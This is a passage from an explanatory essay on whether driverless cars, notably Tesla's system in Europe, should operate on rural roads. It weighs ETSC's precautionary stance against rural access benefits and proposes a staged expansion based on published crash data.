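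By the same calculation, about 80 more people would die if the ADS had a death rate 50% above the human rate. The case for deploying quickly therefore depends on evidence that the system is better on these roads, which is the point in dispute. ETSC's letter to transport ministers argues that no public evidence shows a safety benefit from Tesla's system or rules out new risks. It also says that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires.

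Automated driving could improve rural residents' access to transport as well as their safety. Andrew Griffith, a British opposition politician quoted in Dagens PS, says that buses have almost disappeared from his rural constituency and that self-driving vehicles could take people where they need to go. Per Högberg, a local politician in Sweden, wants Tesla to use his home town of Mullsjö as a test site. Amanda Stretton, a motoring journalist and former racing driver, calls the idea nonsense because rural roads often lack the surfaces, signs and markings the cars need. Kodiak's driverless trucks in Texas are a partial counterexample because they run on unmarked roads.

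Passengers can refuse a driverless ride, but the risk would also fall on people walking along the verge and oncoming drivers, who had not chosen it. Help may also come too late after a rural crash. In NHTSA's 2024 data, 67% of drivers killed in rural areas died at the scene, compared with 50% in urban areas.

Requiring full statistical proof before rural operation would be close to a ban, because a fleet can collect the miles needed for that proof only by driving on rural roads. Safety drivers would reduce the danger, but the crash record would then reflect the performance of the driver and the system together. Approving a system for every rural road based on city results would expose many people to any problem before anyone could detect it.

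Staged expansion avoids both extremes. A developer would first have to test its system on scenarios covering the hazards of its chosen roads and complete enough supervised rural driving to find common failures. Regulators would then limit the size of the first driverless stage according to how many people it could harm if the system turned out to be much worse than expected. In the earlier example, the expected number of deaths over five million rural miles was below 0.25 even at three times the death rate for human drivers. Each later stage would depend on crash and mileage data published by road type, and city results would not count as rural evidence.

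People can still disagree about how large each stage should be. In June 2026 ETSC asked EU countries to hold off until there was open debate and real-world evidence from Dutch roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). That would have made the Netherlands the first stage. Eleven other countries went ahead, so if the system has a problem on rural roads, drivers in 12 countries may encounter it before it shows up in the Dutch data.
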